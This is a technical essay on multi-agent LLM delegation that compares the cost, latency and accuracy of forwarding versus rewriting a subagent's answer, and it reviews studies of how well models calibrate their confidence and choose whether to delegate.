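The delegating model may also reason before doing either. And some programs call the model once more after every function call so that it can write a closing message, which adds a turn. The saving on one question is therefore

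$$S = p_{\text{out}}\,(n_{\text{new}} + r_{\text{new}} - n_{\text{call}} - r_{\text{call}}) - E$$

p_out is the price of one output token from the delegating model, n_new is the length of the rewritten answer, and n_call is the length of the selection call. The two r terms count the reasoning tokens the model writes before the rewritten answer and before the selection call, and E is the cost of any extra turn. In xRouter, E is zero because the program returns the chosen answer as soon as it detects the call.

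The saving depends on the price of the delegating model; the downstream model's price doesn't appear in the formula. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* gives Haiku's price as 10 cents for a million input tokens and 50 cents for a million output tokens, as long as the prompt is no longer than 100,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the company's most capable general model at $8 and $40, 80 times as much. Anthropic recommends Haiku both for routing requests and for doing subtasks that a larger model hands out, so either model could plausibly be the one that delegates.

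The table shows the cost of 1,000 questions, each with a delegated answer of 1,000 tokens. It assumes a rewritten answer of the same length, a selection call of 40 tokens, no reasoning and no extra turn. It leaves out the user's question and the original tool call, which cost the same either way.

| Cost of 1,000 questions, in dollars | Haiku calls Fable | Fable calls Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Downstream model writes the answer | 40.00 | 0.50 |
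| Delegating model reads it | 0.10 | 8.00 |
| Synthesis: delegating model writes 1,000 tokens | 0.50 | 40.00 |
| Selection: delegating model writes 40 tokens | 0.02 | 1.60 |
| Total with synthesis | 40.60 | 48.50 |
| Total with selection | 40.12 | 10.10 |
| Saving | 0.48 (1.2%) | 38.40 (79%) |

The figures would be the same for a pair of OpenAI models. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at the same input and output prices as Fable, and an earlier version listed the cheapest model, GPT-6 Luna, at the same prices as Haiku.

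The first column resembles xRouter, where a small model often calls GPT-5. Selection saves only about 1 per cent of the bill there, so it matters little that xRouter's reward ignores the tokens the router writes itself. The true saving is probably smaller, because an expensive model often reasons at length before it answers. If Fable wrote 4,000 tokens of reasoning for each answer, the saving would fall to about a quarter of 1 per cent.

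But cheaper models, including GPT-5-mini and the small open model GPT-OSS-20B, were also among those xRouter's trained router called most. If Haiku called another copy of Haiku, selection would still save only 48 cents per 1,000 questions, but that would be 44 per cent of a $1.10 bill. The saving might matter to someone running such a system at very large scale.

Selection matters in the second column. Anthropic describes Fable as its strongest lead agent, able to coordinate hundreds of subagents or even more than a thousand, and every word such a model repeats is billed at its own high price.

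### When the saving disappears

Selection may require as much reasoning as synthesis, although Qian and colleagues assume it doesn't. A model deciding whether to adopt an answer unchanged has reason to check it, but it can reword an answer without considering whether it is right. In the example, selection stops saving anything once the model writes 960 more reasoning tokens before selecting than it would before rewriting. That is well within the normal range. In Farmanfarmaian's experiment, a small model wrote about 1,700 tokens on average after reading four solutions to a mathematics problem.

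An extra turn can be even more expensive, because the model has to process the whole conversation again. With a 10,000-token conversation, one more turn with Fable costs 80 dollars per 1,000 questions at the full input price, about twice what selection saved. But a provider can cache the processed form of text the model has already read and charge much less to reuse it. Fable's price for cached input is 0.20 dollars per million tokens, so the same turn would cost about 2 dollars, plus a little for the closing message.

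The selection tool adds a cost even when the model doesn't use it, because developers pay for tool names and descriptions as input tokens in every request, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. A description of 100 tokens, sent to Fable twice per question, would cost 1.60 dollars per 1,000 questions without caching. If Fable selected an answer on only 1 per cent of those questions, it would save 38 cents, which is less than the description would cost. Caching would reduce the description's cost to about 4 cents, so even a tool used this rarely would save a little money.

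A rewritten answer is often shorter than the original. If a user asks for a yes or no and the downstream model returns 1,000 tokens of analysis, a 100-token synthesis takes almost as little compute as a selection call and is a better reply.

Selecting an answer to pass on probably saves energy as well as money, although nobody seems to have measured the energy saving. Ruf and Detyniecki found that output tokens use far more electricity than input tokens, which supports Qian and colleagues' suggestion. However, a 7-billion-parameter router uses little energy per token compared with a much larger model, so xRouter's saving is probably a small part of its total energy use.

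### Waiting time

Selection can save a lot of time even when it saves almost no money. Suppose the large model writes 100 tokens per second and the small one 200. These speeds are invented, and the calculation ignores reading time and network delays. When the small model calls the large one, the user waits 10 seconds for the large model's answer and another 5 for the small model to rewrite it. Selection cuts the 5 seconds to 0.2, which reduces the total wait by about a third but the bill by only 1 per cent. When the large model calls the small one, selection cuts the total wait from 15 seconds to 5.4.

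A person may not notice the time saved, because most chat programs stream a reply, showing each word as the model generates it. In the first case, the user would see the beginning of a synthesised answer after about 10 seconds and the whole of a selected answer after 10.2. A thousand tokens is roughly 750 words, which takes around three minutes to read, so the text would appear much faster than the user could read it. The full saving matters more when the recipient is another program that can't start until it has the complete text.

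Human readers gain more from streaming the downstream model's words as it writes them. In *How to make a sub-agent to respond to the user's question*, a thread on LangChain's forum, DataNoob0723 complained that having a supervisor regenerate long answers was "pretty slow", and the reply recommended streaming as the best fix for the delay. The user would then see the first words almost at once instead of after 10 seconds. But the delegating model can't judge the answer before the user starts reading it, so streaming gives up selection's main advantage over a handoff.

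Developers can also pay double for Anthropic's fast mode for Fable, which is up to 2.5 times as quick. In the second case, fast mode would cut the rewriting from 10 seconds to 4 and add 48 dollars per 1,000 questions. Selection would save more time and reduce the bill.

### LangChain's test of a supervisor

The best-known evidence that paraphrasing causes errors comes from June 2025. Fu-Hinthorn tested GPT-4o on the first 100 retail tasks from a modified version of τ-bench, a benchmark in which a model handles customer-service requests using tools and a set of rules. LangChain added six unrelated domains, including a pharmacy, a restaurant and Spotify playlists, to test whether the system could cope with irrelevant material. Each domain had 19 tools and its own instructions.

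Fu-Hinthorn compared three designs. In the first, a single agent had all the tools. In the second, called a swarm, specialised agents could hand the conversation to each other and reply directly to the customer. In the third, a supervisor delegated to the specialised agents, and only the supervisor could reply.

The swarm scored slightly higher than the supervisor however many domains were added, and the supervisor always used more tokens. Fu-Hinthorn attributes both differences to "translation", meaning that the supervisor had to restate what each agent wrote and sometimes did so wrongly. But in a swarm the active agent also stays in the conversation and receives the customer's next message itself, so paraphrasing may not explain the whole gap.

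The supervisor had originally done much worse. Three changes together raised its score by nearly 50 per cent:

- LangChain removed the supervisor's routing messages from the text that the specialised agents saw.
- It gave the supervisor the `forward_message` tool.
- It tried different names for the tools that call the agents, such as "delegate_to" and "transfer_to" followed by the agent's name.

Only the forwarding tool stops the supervisor from paraphrasing. Removing the routing messages helps the agents write better answers, and the new names affect how the supervisor delegates. Fu-Hinthorn does not report how much each change contributed, so it's unclear how much of the 50 per cent came from forwarding. Even with all three changes, "translation" remained the main source of the supervisor's mistakes. This suggests either that GPT-4o often paraphrased when it could have forwarded or that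 forwarding didn't suit many of the messages.

The tasks also favoured forwarding, because each needed only one specialised agent. The test is a year and a half old and used GPT-4o, which is several generations behind current models. There seems to be no published repeat with a newer model, nor any test that adds and removes a forwarding tool while keeping everything else the same, though such a test would cost little to run.

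### Evidence from document editing

More recent evidence on rewriting comes from a different task, document editing. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had 19 models edit real documents from 52 fields, including accounting ledgers, recipes and sheet music. Every edit came with an instruction to reverse it. For example, a model had to split a ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back into one ledger in date order in a new session. A perfect model would restore the original, so any difference from the original counted as damage.

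The researchers wrote a separate scoring program for each field so that harmless rewording wouldn't lower the score. In a recipe, changing 200 grams of butter to 0.2 kilograms has no effect on the score, but changing it to 800 grams lowers the score a lot. This kind of measure also suits delegation, where the worry is that the content changes along with the wording.

After 20 edits, the three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had lost 25 per cent of the content on average. This is weak evidence of how much a model would lose by relaying an answer, because a delegating model normally rewrites an answer only once and doesn't have to reorganise it. The models in Laban and colleagues' test also had to ignore 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related but irrelevant documents.

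The results for short documents and few edits are closer to delegation:

| Content preserved by GPT-5.4 | After 2 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Document of 1,000 tokens | 97.3% | 91.4% |
| Document of 4,000 tokens | 94.1% | 79.0% |
| Document of 10,000 tokens | 90.1% | 59.9% |

A 1,000-token document lost 2.7 per cent of its content after two demanding edits. An answer of that length should lose considerably less when restated once, though I expect it would sometimes lose something. Nobody has measured this directly.

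The damage is also uneven, which the averages don't show. Laban and colleagues found that models usually restored a document almost perfectly but occasionally ruined part of it. Drops of at least 10 points in a single round of editing and reversing caused about 80 per cent of the total loss. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best ones mostly replaced it with something wrong, which is harder for a reader to notice. If paraphrasing behaves the same way, a developer who reads 20 relayed answers and finds nothing wrong still has little evidence that the paraphrasing is reliable.

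The same study gives a reason not to rely too much on LangChain's result. GPT-4o, the model that garbled its agents' messages in LangChain's 2025 test, was one of the worst of the 19 models at preserving text. Its score fell by at least 10 points in the first round in 77 per cent of runs, compared with 14 per cent for GPT-5.4. A supervisor built on a current model would probably make far fewer such mistakes.

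Rewriting is more worrying when it happens repeatedly. In some systems a downstream model delegates in turn, so several models may rewrite an answer before it reaches the user. If each of five models preserved 99 per cent of the content, about 95 per cent would remain. If each model instead selected an answer and passed it on unchanged, all of the content would remain, including any errors. Whether rewriting would repair more than it damaged is a separate question.

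### How current frameworks return an answer unchanged

Developers have several ways to show the user the downstream model's own words. LangChain's guide to multi-agent systems rates its standard designs on how well they let a specialised agent talk to the user directly. It gives five stars out of five to handoffs, three to routers, and one to subagents, whose results all go back through a main agent.

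In the guide's coffee example, a handoff takes three model calls and a subagent takes four. If the user repeats the order, the totals are five and eight. With a forwarding tool, the subagent design would still need its extra call, but that call's output would be shorter.

The forum reply to DataNoob0723, which is not official documentation, lists more options. A developer can make the worker the last step, so that the run ends with its answer. The worker can have a tool called something like `final_answer`, which it calls when its text is ready for the user. Or the worker can interrupt the run to show the user a message, and perhaps collect a reply, before the run continues.

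These methods differ mainly in who decides that the answer is good enough:

| Method | Who decides | Does the delegating model read the answer first? |
|---|---|---|
| Selection or forwarding tool | Delegating model | Yes |
| Handoff | Delegating model, before the answer exists | No |
| Worker as the last step, or a tool with direct return | Developer, in advance | No |
| `final_answer` tool | Downstream model | No |
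| Streaming the worker's text | Developer, in advance | Not before the user does |

With the `final_answer` tool, the model that wrote the answer also approves it. Models are often overconfident about answers they have already given, so this seems a poor arrangement for anything important, but it is quick and may be adequate for looking up an order number.

### Objections to returning answers verbatim

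DataNoob0723 then asked what to do when a task needs more than one subagent. Forwarding doesn't work well in that case. In one of LangChain's examples, a user asks for a comparison of Python, JavaScript and Rust for web development, and three agents each know one language. None of them writes a comparison, so no agent's answer is suitable to forward. Handoffs don't help either. LangChain estimates that they would need at least seven calls and 14,000 tokens because the agents have to work one after another, while subagents working in parallel would need five calls and about 9,000 tokens.

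The delegating model could write a short comparison and have the program insert the three answers below it. This would keep the original wording and save output tokens, but the user asked for a comparison and would mostly get three separate essays. Synthesizing the answers is better here, although it is likely to introduce mistakes. Laban and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 had more trouble splitting, merging and classifying material than making local changes to a text.

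Tone and format are easier to deal with. A downstream model may answer in English when the user wrote in Spanish, or produce a long report when the user wanted one sentence. The delegating model can often prevent this by putting the requirements in its call, as xRouter allows. Having Fable write fifty tokens of extra instructions would cost about 2 dollars per 1,000 questions, compared with the 38 dollars that selection saves. If the delegating model doesn't predict the problem, it can still rewrite the answer, so a system with a selection tool loses nothing by also allowing synthesis.

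A more serious objection is that the answer may contain private or unsafe content. Suppose a downstream model can read a shop's customer records, and its answer about a late parcel includes a staff note describing the customer as a suspected fraudster. A delegating model that rewrites the answer may leave the note out, while one that forwards it must send the whole answer or refuse to send it. But the model will only refuse if it notices the note, and then it could equally remove the note in a rewrite. If it doesn't notice, a summary may still drop the note by accident, which is an advantage of rewriting, though not one a sensible developer would rely on.

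A separate filter is a better safeguard for both methods. It can check the final text for personal data or dangerous instructions without rewriting the rest, and it works the same way whichever model wrote the text. It must run before the user sees anything, so it is hard to combine with streaming. Developers can also act before a model answers. With Fable 5.2, for example, Anthropic automatically sends many queries about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models, whose responses go to the user.

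The last objection concerns responsibility. When a delegating model forwards an answer, the user reads unedited text from a model that may have had no information about the user or the purpose of the question. LangChain describes the extra call in its subagent design as a tradeoff for "centralized control", and forwarding appears to give up some of that control.

How much forwarding gives away depends on what the delegating model does with its control. Yang and colleagues' models repeated 40 per cent of planted false claims in their own summaries, so rewriting a text is weak evidence that a model checked it. The company that runs the system is answerable to its users in either case, and forwarding makes mistakes easier to trace. Qian and colleagues' system logs which models it called and what it asked them. If the user received a stored answer word for word, that log is enough to identify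 the model that wrote a wrong sentence. If the delegating model synthesised the reply, someone has to compare it with the delegated answer to find out which model made the error.

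## When a delegated answer deserves trust, and how well models judge it

A delegating model has to tell when a delegated answer is right, because rewriting helps if it mostly changes wrong answers, and passing answers on is safe if most of those passed on are right. For simple questions, probability theory gives an ideal way to judge whether an answer is right, and experiments show how close models come to it.

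### Weighing two answers that disagree

Suppose a question has two possible answers. The delegating model gives its own answer a probability p of being right, and the downstream model gets questions of this kind right with probability q. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one model doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely. If the two disagree, exactly one of them is right. By Bayes' rule, the delegating model's confidence in its own answer should become

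$$p' = \frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q) + (1-p)q}$$

If the delegating model is 60 per cent confident and an adviser with 80 per cent accuracy disagrees, its confidence should fall to 0.12/0.44, or about 27 per cent, so it should give up its answer. If it started at 90 per cent, its confidence should fall only to 0.18/0.26, or about 69 per cent, so it should keep its answer. In general, its confidence stays above one half exactly when its initial confidence is greater than the adviser's accuracy, so the ideal choice is the answer of whichever model is more reliable on the question. Real models can depart a long way from this rule. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* found that Gemma overreacted to opposing advice.

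With more than two options, both answers may be wrong, but the same comparison still shows which is more likely to be right, as long as each model's errors are spread evenly over the wrong options.

The rule works with rough estimates. If a delegating model believes its adviser is right 80 per cent of the time and the true figure is 90, it chooses badly only when its own confidence lies between those two numbers. In those cases, its accuracy is at most 10 points lower than it could have been. A small model that calls a much stronger one can usually make the right choice without knowing either model's accuracy precisely.

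However, q has to be the downstream model's accuracy on the kind of question being asked. GPT-5's 89 per cent on competition mathematics is a poor guide to whether it knows when a recent novel came out. The rule also ignores any proof or quoted source that comes with the delegated answer, though these can give the delegating model much better evidence than the downstream model's track record.

### Why agreement can prove little

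If the adviser in the first example agrees, the delegating model's confidence should rise from 60 to 86 per cent. That figure is too high if the two models tend to make mistakes on the same questions. The table shows 100 invented two-option questions on which the delegating model gets 60 right and the downstream model 80:

| Out of 100 questions | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
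| Both right | 48 | 56 |
| Both wrong | 8 | 16 |
| Only the delegating model right | 12 | 4 |
| Only the downstream model right | 32 | 24 |
| Chance that a shared answer is right | 86% | 78% |
| Chance that the delegating model is right when they disagree | 27% | 14% |

When two models tend to make the same errors, their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right. If they always gave the same answer, agreement would leave the delegating model's confidence unchanged at 60 per cent. But correlated errors here make disagreement stronger evidence that the weaker model is wrong, because it is seldom right when the stronger one is wrong. The weaker model should therefore defer more readily when they disagree.

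Real models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. On HELM, a collection of benchmarks, each question had three wrong options, so random errors would match a third of the time. Two related Llama models chose the same wrong option 97 per cent of the time. Matches were more common between models that shared a developer or architecture, and between models that were both accurate. More accurate models therefore don't necessarily provide more independent evidence.

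In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of them. Weak models may explain part of the vote's shortfall, but correlated errors must also contribute. If 15 models were each right only 75 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 98 per cent of the time.

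For the same reason, a model learns little when it asks the same downstream model a question again and gets the same answer. A copy of the delegating model can still provide new evidence if it has different information, as in *Lost in Delegation*, where only the downstream copies could search the web.

### When a check is worth its price

A delegating model can also pay for a check, for example by calling a verifier. Suppose a delegated answer has an 80 per cent chance of being right, passing on a wrong answer loses 10 units, and an expert who is always right charges 3 units. Without a check, passing the answer on is better than asking the expert, because it loses only 2 units on average.

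Suppose a verifier approves 90 per cent of right answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it approves 72 right ones and 6 wrong ones, and rejects 8 right ones and 14 wrong ones. If the model passes on the approved answers and sends the other 22 questions to the expert, the average cost per question is 0.60 units for the remaining errors and 0.66 for the expert, or 1.26 in total. The check saves 0.74 units per question, so it is worth using if it costs less than that.

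If the expert charged 7 units, the same check would be worthless. A rejected answer is wrong in 14 of 22 cases, so passing it on would lose about 6.4 units on average, which is less than the expert's fee. The model would therefore pass on the answer whatever the result of the check. A rejection still lowers the chance that the answer is right from 80 to 36 per cent, but a check has value only if one of its possible results would change the decision.

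### Scenarios with a known best decision

In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested whether models make such decisions well. They wrote 324 scenarios in which a model makes three decisions in a row about working with an imperfect partner, such as whether to delegate a job, test the partner or pay for a safer alternative. Every scenario states the probabilities and costs, so the researchers could calculate the best action at each point.

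In one scenario, the model must complete a job of type X, then one of type Y, then another of type X. It can delegate each job to a partner for free or pay for a backup that always succeeds. For each type of job, there is a 70 per cent chance that the partner is good and succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Otherwise it is weak and succeeds 30 per cent of the time. After the first job, a software change may alter the partner's ability at X.

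If the partner succeeds at the first job, the chance that it is good at X rises from 70 to 87.5 per cent. The possible software change lowers this to 72.5 per cent, which gives the partner a 73.5 per cent chance of succeeding at the last job. A failure there costs 12 units, so delegating costs 12 × 0.265 = 3.18 on average, slightly less than the backup's fee of 3.5. If the partner fails at the first job, delegating the last one costs 5.88 on average, so the model should buy the backup. The result of the Y job should make no difference, because ability at Y is independent of ability at X.

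Chu and Huang ran seven models once on each scenario:

| Model | Best decisions | Best at all three stages | Needless tests, out of 32 chances | Invested in learning, out of 15 chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.0% | 96.9% | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.2% | 81.5% | 26 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 91.0% | 74.7% | 13 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.1% | 77.8% | 5 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.0% | 62.3% | 29 | 1 |
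| Qwen3.8 27B | 81.0% | 56.5% | 14 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 58.3% | 21 | 0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol made almost no mistakes. The other six models together bought 108 tests that were not worth their price. Of these, 61 could not have improved any later decision, and the other 47 were useful but cost more than they saved. In one scenario, six models paid 0.30 units for a test that saved only 0.046.

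Claude Haiku 4.5 also failed to buy 8 of 42 tests that were worth the price, and Qwen failed to buy 5, so a general instruction to check less would not fix the problem.

The last column of the table covers a cheaper way to learn about a partner, which is to work with it and observe the results. In 15 scenarios, the best first action cost slightly more in the first round but showed the model how reliable a partner was. For example, a model could reserve routes from two advisers or rely on one. Reserving both routes was slightly cheaper in the first round but showed only whether at least one had worked. Relying on one adviser showed whether that adviser was reliable, and reduced the expected total cost from 9.28 to 8.68. Claude Sonnet 5 made the short-sighted choice in 14 of the 15 scenarios, but it bought the audit in all seven related scenarios that offered similar information as an explicit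 audit. It seems to have taken the value of information into account only when the scenario presented it as a test.

Most models reacted to evidence in the right direction. Chu and Huang wrote 36 pairs of histories that differed in what the partner had done or in the rules it followed. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly changed or kept its decision in all 36 pairs, but it made the best available decision for both histories in only 31. In one pair, the best choice was to keep the partner's ordinary contract after a success and switch to one that rewarded performance after a failure. Sonnet and Gemini instead chose the performance contract after a success and an even more expensive guaranteed contract after a failure. They were right to become more cautious after the failure, but they were too cautious in both cases.

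The mistakes were usually small. Even Claude Haiku 4.5 lost only 8 per cent, on average, of the difference between the best and worst available actions. Chu and Huang counted unreadable replies as errors, which lowered the scores of DeepSeek and Qwen.

### What exact probabilities fixed and broke

A model can choose badly because it miscalculates its partner's reliability or because it draws the wrong conclusion from a correct figure. To separate these causes, Chu and Huang repeated 24 of the scenarios and gave the models the exact probability of each possible state of the partner. In the three-job example, a model whose partner had succeeded at the first job would be told that the partner now had a 72.5 per cent chance of being good at X, but it would still have to work out which action was cheapest.

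Across 396 pairs of readable decisions with the same history, the probabilities improved the decision in 18 and made it worse in 10. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six earlier errors but made three new ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of eight but made five new ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had made no errors before, made one.

Qwen appeared to gain the most, with the number of scenarios in which it made three optimal decisions rising from 12 to 20. But its original reply had been unreadable in six of the eight improved decisions, so most of the gain came from producing a valid reply. The models were already right in most cases, which left little room for improvement. Still, supplying correct beliefs about the partner should have removed the errors without creating new ones if wrong beliefs had been the only problem.

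These scenarios are much easier than real delegation in one respect, because they give the model the rules that govern its partner's reliability. In real delegation, no one tells the model that a downstream model has a 70 per cent chance of being good and that a good one succeeds nine times in ten. The delegating model also seldom learns whether an answer it passed on was right. The scenarios are also short, and *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models update their beliefs in a roughly Bayesian way at first but get worse at it over longer interactions.

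### Knowing one's own accuracy

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) uses a game that gives the model less help. The model and an invented teammate work together to get as many questions right as possible. The model first sees 50 earlier questions with its own answers, and learns which ones the teammate got right but not which of its own answers were right. It then either answers each new question or delegates it to the teammate.

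The questions came from GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, and SimpleQA, which has obscure factual ones. Ackerman used a multiple-choice and a short-answer version of each. He had tested the models on the same questions beforehand, so he could check whether they delegated the ones they would have got wrong.

Models were only slightly more likely to answer a question themselves, rather than delegate it, if they had got it right before. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the correlation never exceeded 0.3, after allowing for visible signs of difficulty such as topic and length. The correlation between answering without delegating and the model's earlier certainty, measured from the probabilities it gave to the options, reached almost 0.5 for the best model. Some models evidently used their uncertainty to decide when to delegate, but it was a poor guide to whether they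 were right. When a right and a wrong answer were picked at random, the model had given the right one a higher probability in only 50 to 75 per cent of cases, where 50 per cent is chance.

Models also relied on misleading signs of difficulty. Several delegated more often when a question asked for a number, although they were better than average at those questions. Claude Opus 4.1's explanations of its decisions usually described the teammate's record roughly correctly, but sometimes included a made-up figure for its own. One explanation put its score on the earlier questions at 22 per cent, and another put it at 64 per cent.

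A team gains from delegation only if it does better than its stronger member would alone. Suppose a model and its teammate each get 60 per cent of questions right and their errors are independent. At least one of them is then right on 84 per cent of questions, so choosing well between their answers could raise the score by as much as 24 points. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved such a gain, of 5.4 points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. Most teams scored well below their stronger member.

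Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, found similarly poor choices in newer models. They tested nine open models on two sets of multi-step reasoning questions. Left alone, the models called a tool a median of 5.6 percentage points more often on questions they would have got wrong than on those they would have got right.

Saxena and Upadhyay then inserted one sentence at the end of the model's reasoning, either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer". The model could continue reasoning before it decided whether to call a tool. The doubtful sentence raised the rate of tool calls by a median of 20.6 points over the confident one, and by 53 to 70 points in two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3. But the models acted on the doubt whether or not it was justified. Only 42 per cent of the changed decisions matched what the model could do alone,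 about 2 points more than if the changes had fallen on random questions.

In another version, the tool was a free expert that the prompt described as always correct. A model with even slight doubt about its answer therefore risked nothing by asking, but the models still answered between 19 and 96 per cent of the questions themselves, depending on the model and the task.

### Estimating the other model's accuracy

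Models are better at noticing that a partner is reliable. Almost all the models in Ackerman's game delegated more often to a more accurate teammate. But some hardly delegated at all, even when the teammate had got all 50 earlier questions right. OpenAI's models were especially reluctant to delegate, GPT-5 most of all. The untrained GPT models in xRouter's tests also mostly answered directly.

A model's stated trust in its partners may also differ from its choices. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, first asked eight models from 2023 and 2024 to rate their trust in a human expert and an algorithm on 27 tasks, from diagnosing a disease to recommending music. Every model gave the human a higher average rating, by 5 to 31 points on a scale from 1 to 100. Calling the algorithm an "LLM agent" increased the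 gap.

The researchers then showed the same models ten past predictions by an expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the outcomes. One was right 90 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent, and the model had to bet 100 dollars on one of them. The models now favoured the algorithm. When the task was to predict students' performance, they bet on the algorithm 69.9 per cent of the time, although it was the better predictor in only half of the trials.

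Bo and colleagues repeated both experiments in January 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models favoured algorithms more in their ratings than in their bets, reversing the earlier pattern. They were also much better at picking the stronger predictor. In the researchers' regressions, the estimated chance that one of the smaller models would bet on the human when the human was better rose from about 31 per cent in 2024 to about 93 per cent in 2026.

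Newer models can therefore use a clear track record to tell which predictor is better. The task was easy, though, because one predictor was far better than the other and the models could see the outcomes. A developer who wants to know how a model will treat delegated answers should test how it uses them, because the model's stated trust is a poor guide.

### Acting on confidence

There is good evidence that models' confidence influences what they do. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions twice, first requiring an answer and then allowing it to decline. The second time, they also told it that some questions might have no correct option. GPT-4o declined to answer 56.6 per cent of the questions, and its confidence in the first round predicted which ones far better than question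 difficulty did. At a confidence of about 77 per cent, it was equally likely to answer or decline.

To test whether confidence was the cause, the researchers made a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, more or less confident by changing its internal activity. The share of questions it declined fell from 66.5 per cent at the lowest confidence setting to 7.0 per cent at the highest.

But GPT-4o used its confidence inefficiently. It got 63.7 per cent of all the questions right when it had to answer, and 69.1 per cent of those it chose to answer. Its confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one in 90 per cent of comparisons, so if it had answered the same number of questions but chosen those on which it was most confident, it should have got at least 80 per cent of them right.

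In a later part of the experiment, the researchers told the models to ask another model for advice whenever their confidence fell below a given threshold, which is close to delegation. Given the same prompt as the other models, Gemma asked for advice less than 5 per cent of the time until the threshold reached 80 per cent. Kumaran and colleagues then tested 20 paraphrases of that prompt. At a threshold of 100 per cent, Gemma asked for advice more than 80 per cent of the time with 13 of them. The developer's wording of the instruction may therefore strongly affect whether a model acts on its confidence.

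Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found a much more serious failure. They told ten models that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points, and declining to answer scored 0. If a model's confidence is c, answering is worth c − (1 − c)λ points on average, so it should answer only when

$$c \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

A model should answer only if it is at least 91 per cent confident when the penalty is 10 points, and at least 99 per cent confident when it is 100 points. The models almost never declined to answer, whatever the penalty. Telling them to use their confidence to decide made almost no difference.

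GPT-5-mini's results on GPQA show that this can happen even when a model's confidence is fairly accurate. For penalties of 10 or more, its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 9 percentage points on average, but only 16 per cent of its decisions followed from that confidence. Its average score, divided by 1 + λ to make different penalties comparable, was −0.181. Applying the rule to its stated confidence would have raised the score to 0.007. A model that never answered would have scored 0, so nearly all the gain would have come from answering less.

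On Humanity's Last Exam, the models' confidence was also badly wrong. Gemini 3 Flash's average confidence was 89 per cent, about 50 points away from its accuracy. Models most need to delegate questions like these, but they can't rely on their confidence when answering them, or on their usual way of acting on it.

### Which part is weakest

In these experiments, models are weakest at acting on what they know. GPT-5-mini answered even when its stated confidence was too low to justify answering, and other models bought tests that couldn't change their decisions. Models are better at judging their own accuracy. Their confidence is often useful on ordinary questions but can be unreliable on very hard ones. They seem best at estimating a partner's accuracy, at least when they can see a clear record.

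GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly perfect decisions when it knew the rules, so at least one current model can act well on good information. In practice, a delegating model usually has only a name and a short description of each downstream model, and no record of how often that model has been right. For a model as capable as Sol, the lack of that record may now be a larger obstacle than difficulty using it.

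## Mechanisms for deciding whether to adopt a delegated answer

Even a capable delegating model needs some sign that a particular answer is right. A developer can supply one in several ways, the simplest of which is a score with a cut-off.

### Thresholds in a cascade

In a cascade, a cheap model answers first, and the program either accepts the answer or sends the question to a more expensive model. FrugalGPT, which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou introduced in 2023, uses a separate scoring model to rate each answer and decide whether to try the next model. No model in the cascade rewrites the accepted answer before the user sees it.

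The best threshold depends on the next model as well as on the current answer. Suppose the current answer is right with probability q₁, the next model would be right with probability q₂ at a cost of c, and a right answer is worth V. Escalating pays when (q₂ − q₁)V is greater than c, so the program should accept the answer when

$$q_1 \ge q_2 - \frac{c}{V}$$

The threshold is 80 per cent if the next model gets 90 per cent of such questions right, a call to it costs 2 cents, and a right answer is worth 20 cents.

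AutoMix, another early cascade, drops the separate scorer and has the answering model check its own answer several times. Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiSRouter*, instead trained each model to say "I don't know" when it would probably be wrong, which passes the question to the next larger model. During reinforcement learning, a right answer earned 1, a wrong one earned 0, and declining earned (1 − α)^γ, where α is the weight given to cost and γ was 0.5. A model that would be right with probability p earns p on average by answering, so it should answer only when

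$$p > (1-\alpha)^{\gamma}$$

With α at 0.5, the threshold is about 71 per cent. It rises to 89 per cent when α is 0.2 and falls to 45 per cent when α is 0.8.

The researchers tested a cascade of five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on seven benchmarks of school mathematics, general knowledge and reading. They gave each model a nominal cost between 0.1 and 0.9, and measured utility as accuracy minus α times the average cost. These are the results with α at 0.5:

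| Method | Accuracy | Average cost | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model every time | 85% | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| AutoMix | 58% | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| FrugalGPT | 63% | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| DiSRouter | 77% | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Perfect routing | 93% | 0.29 | 0.79 |

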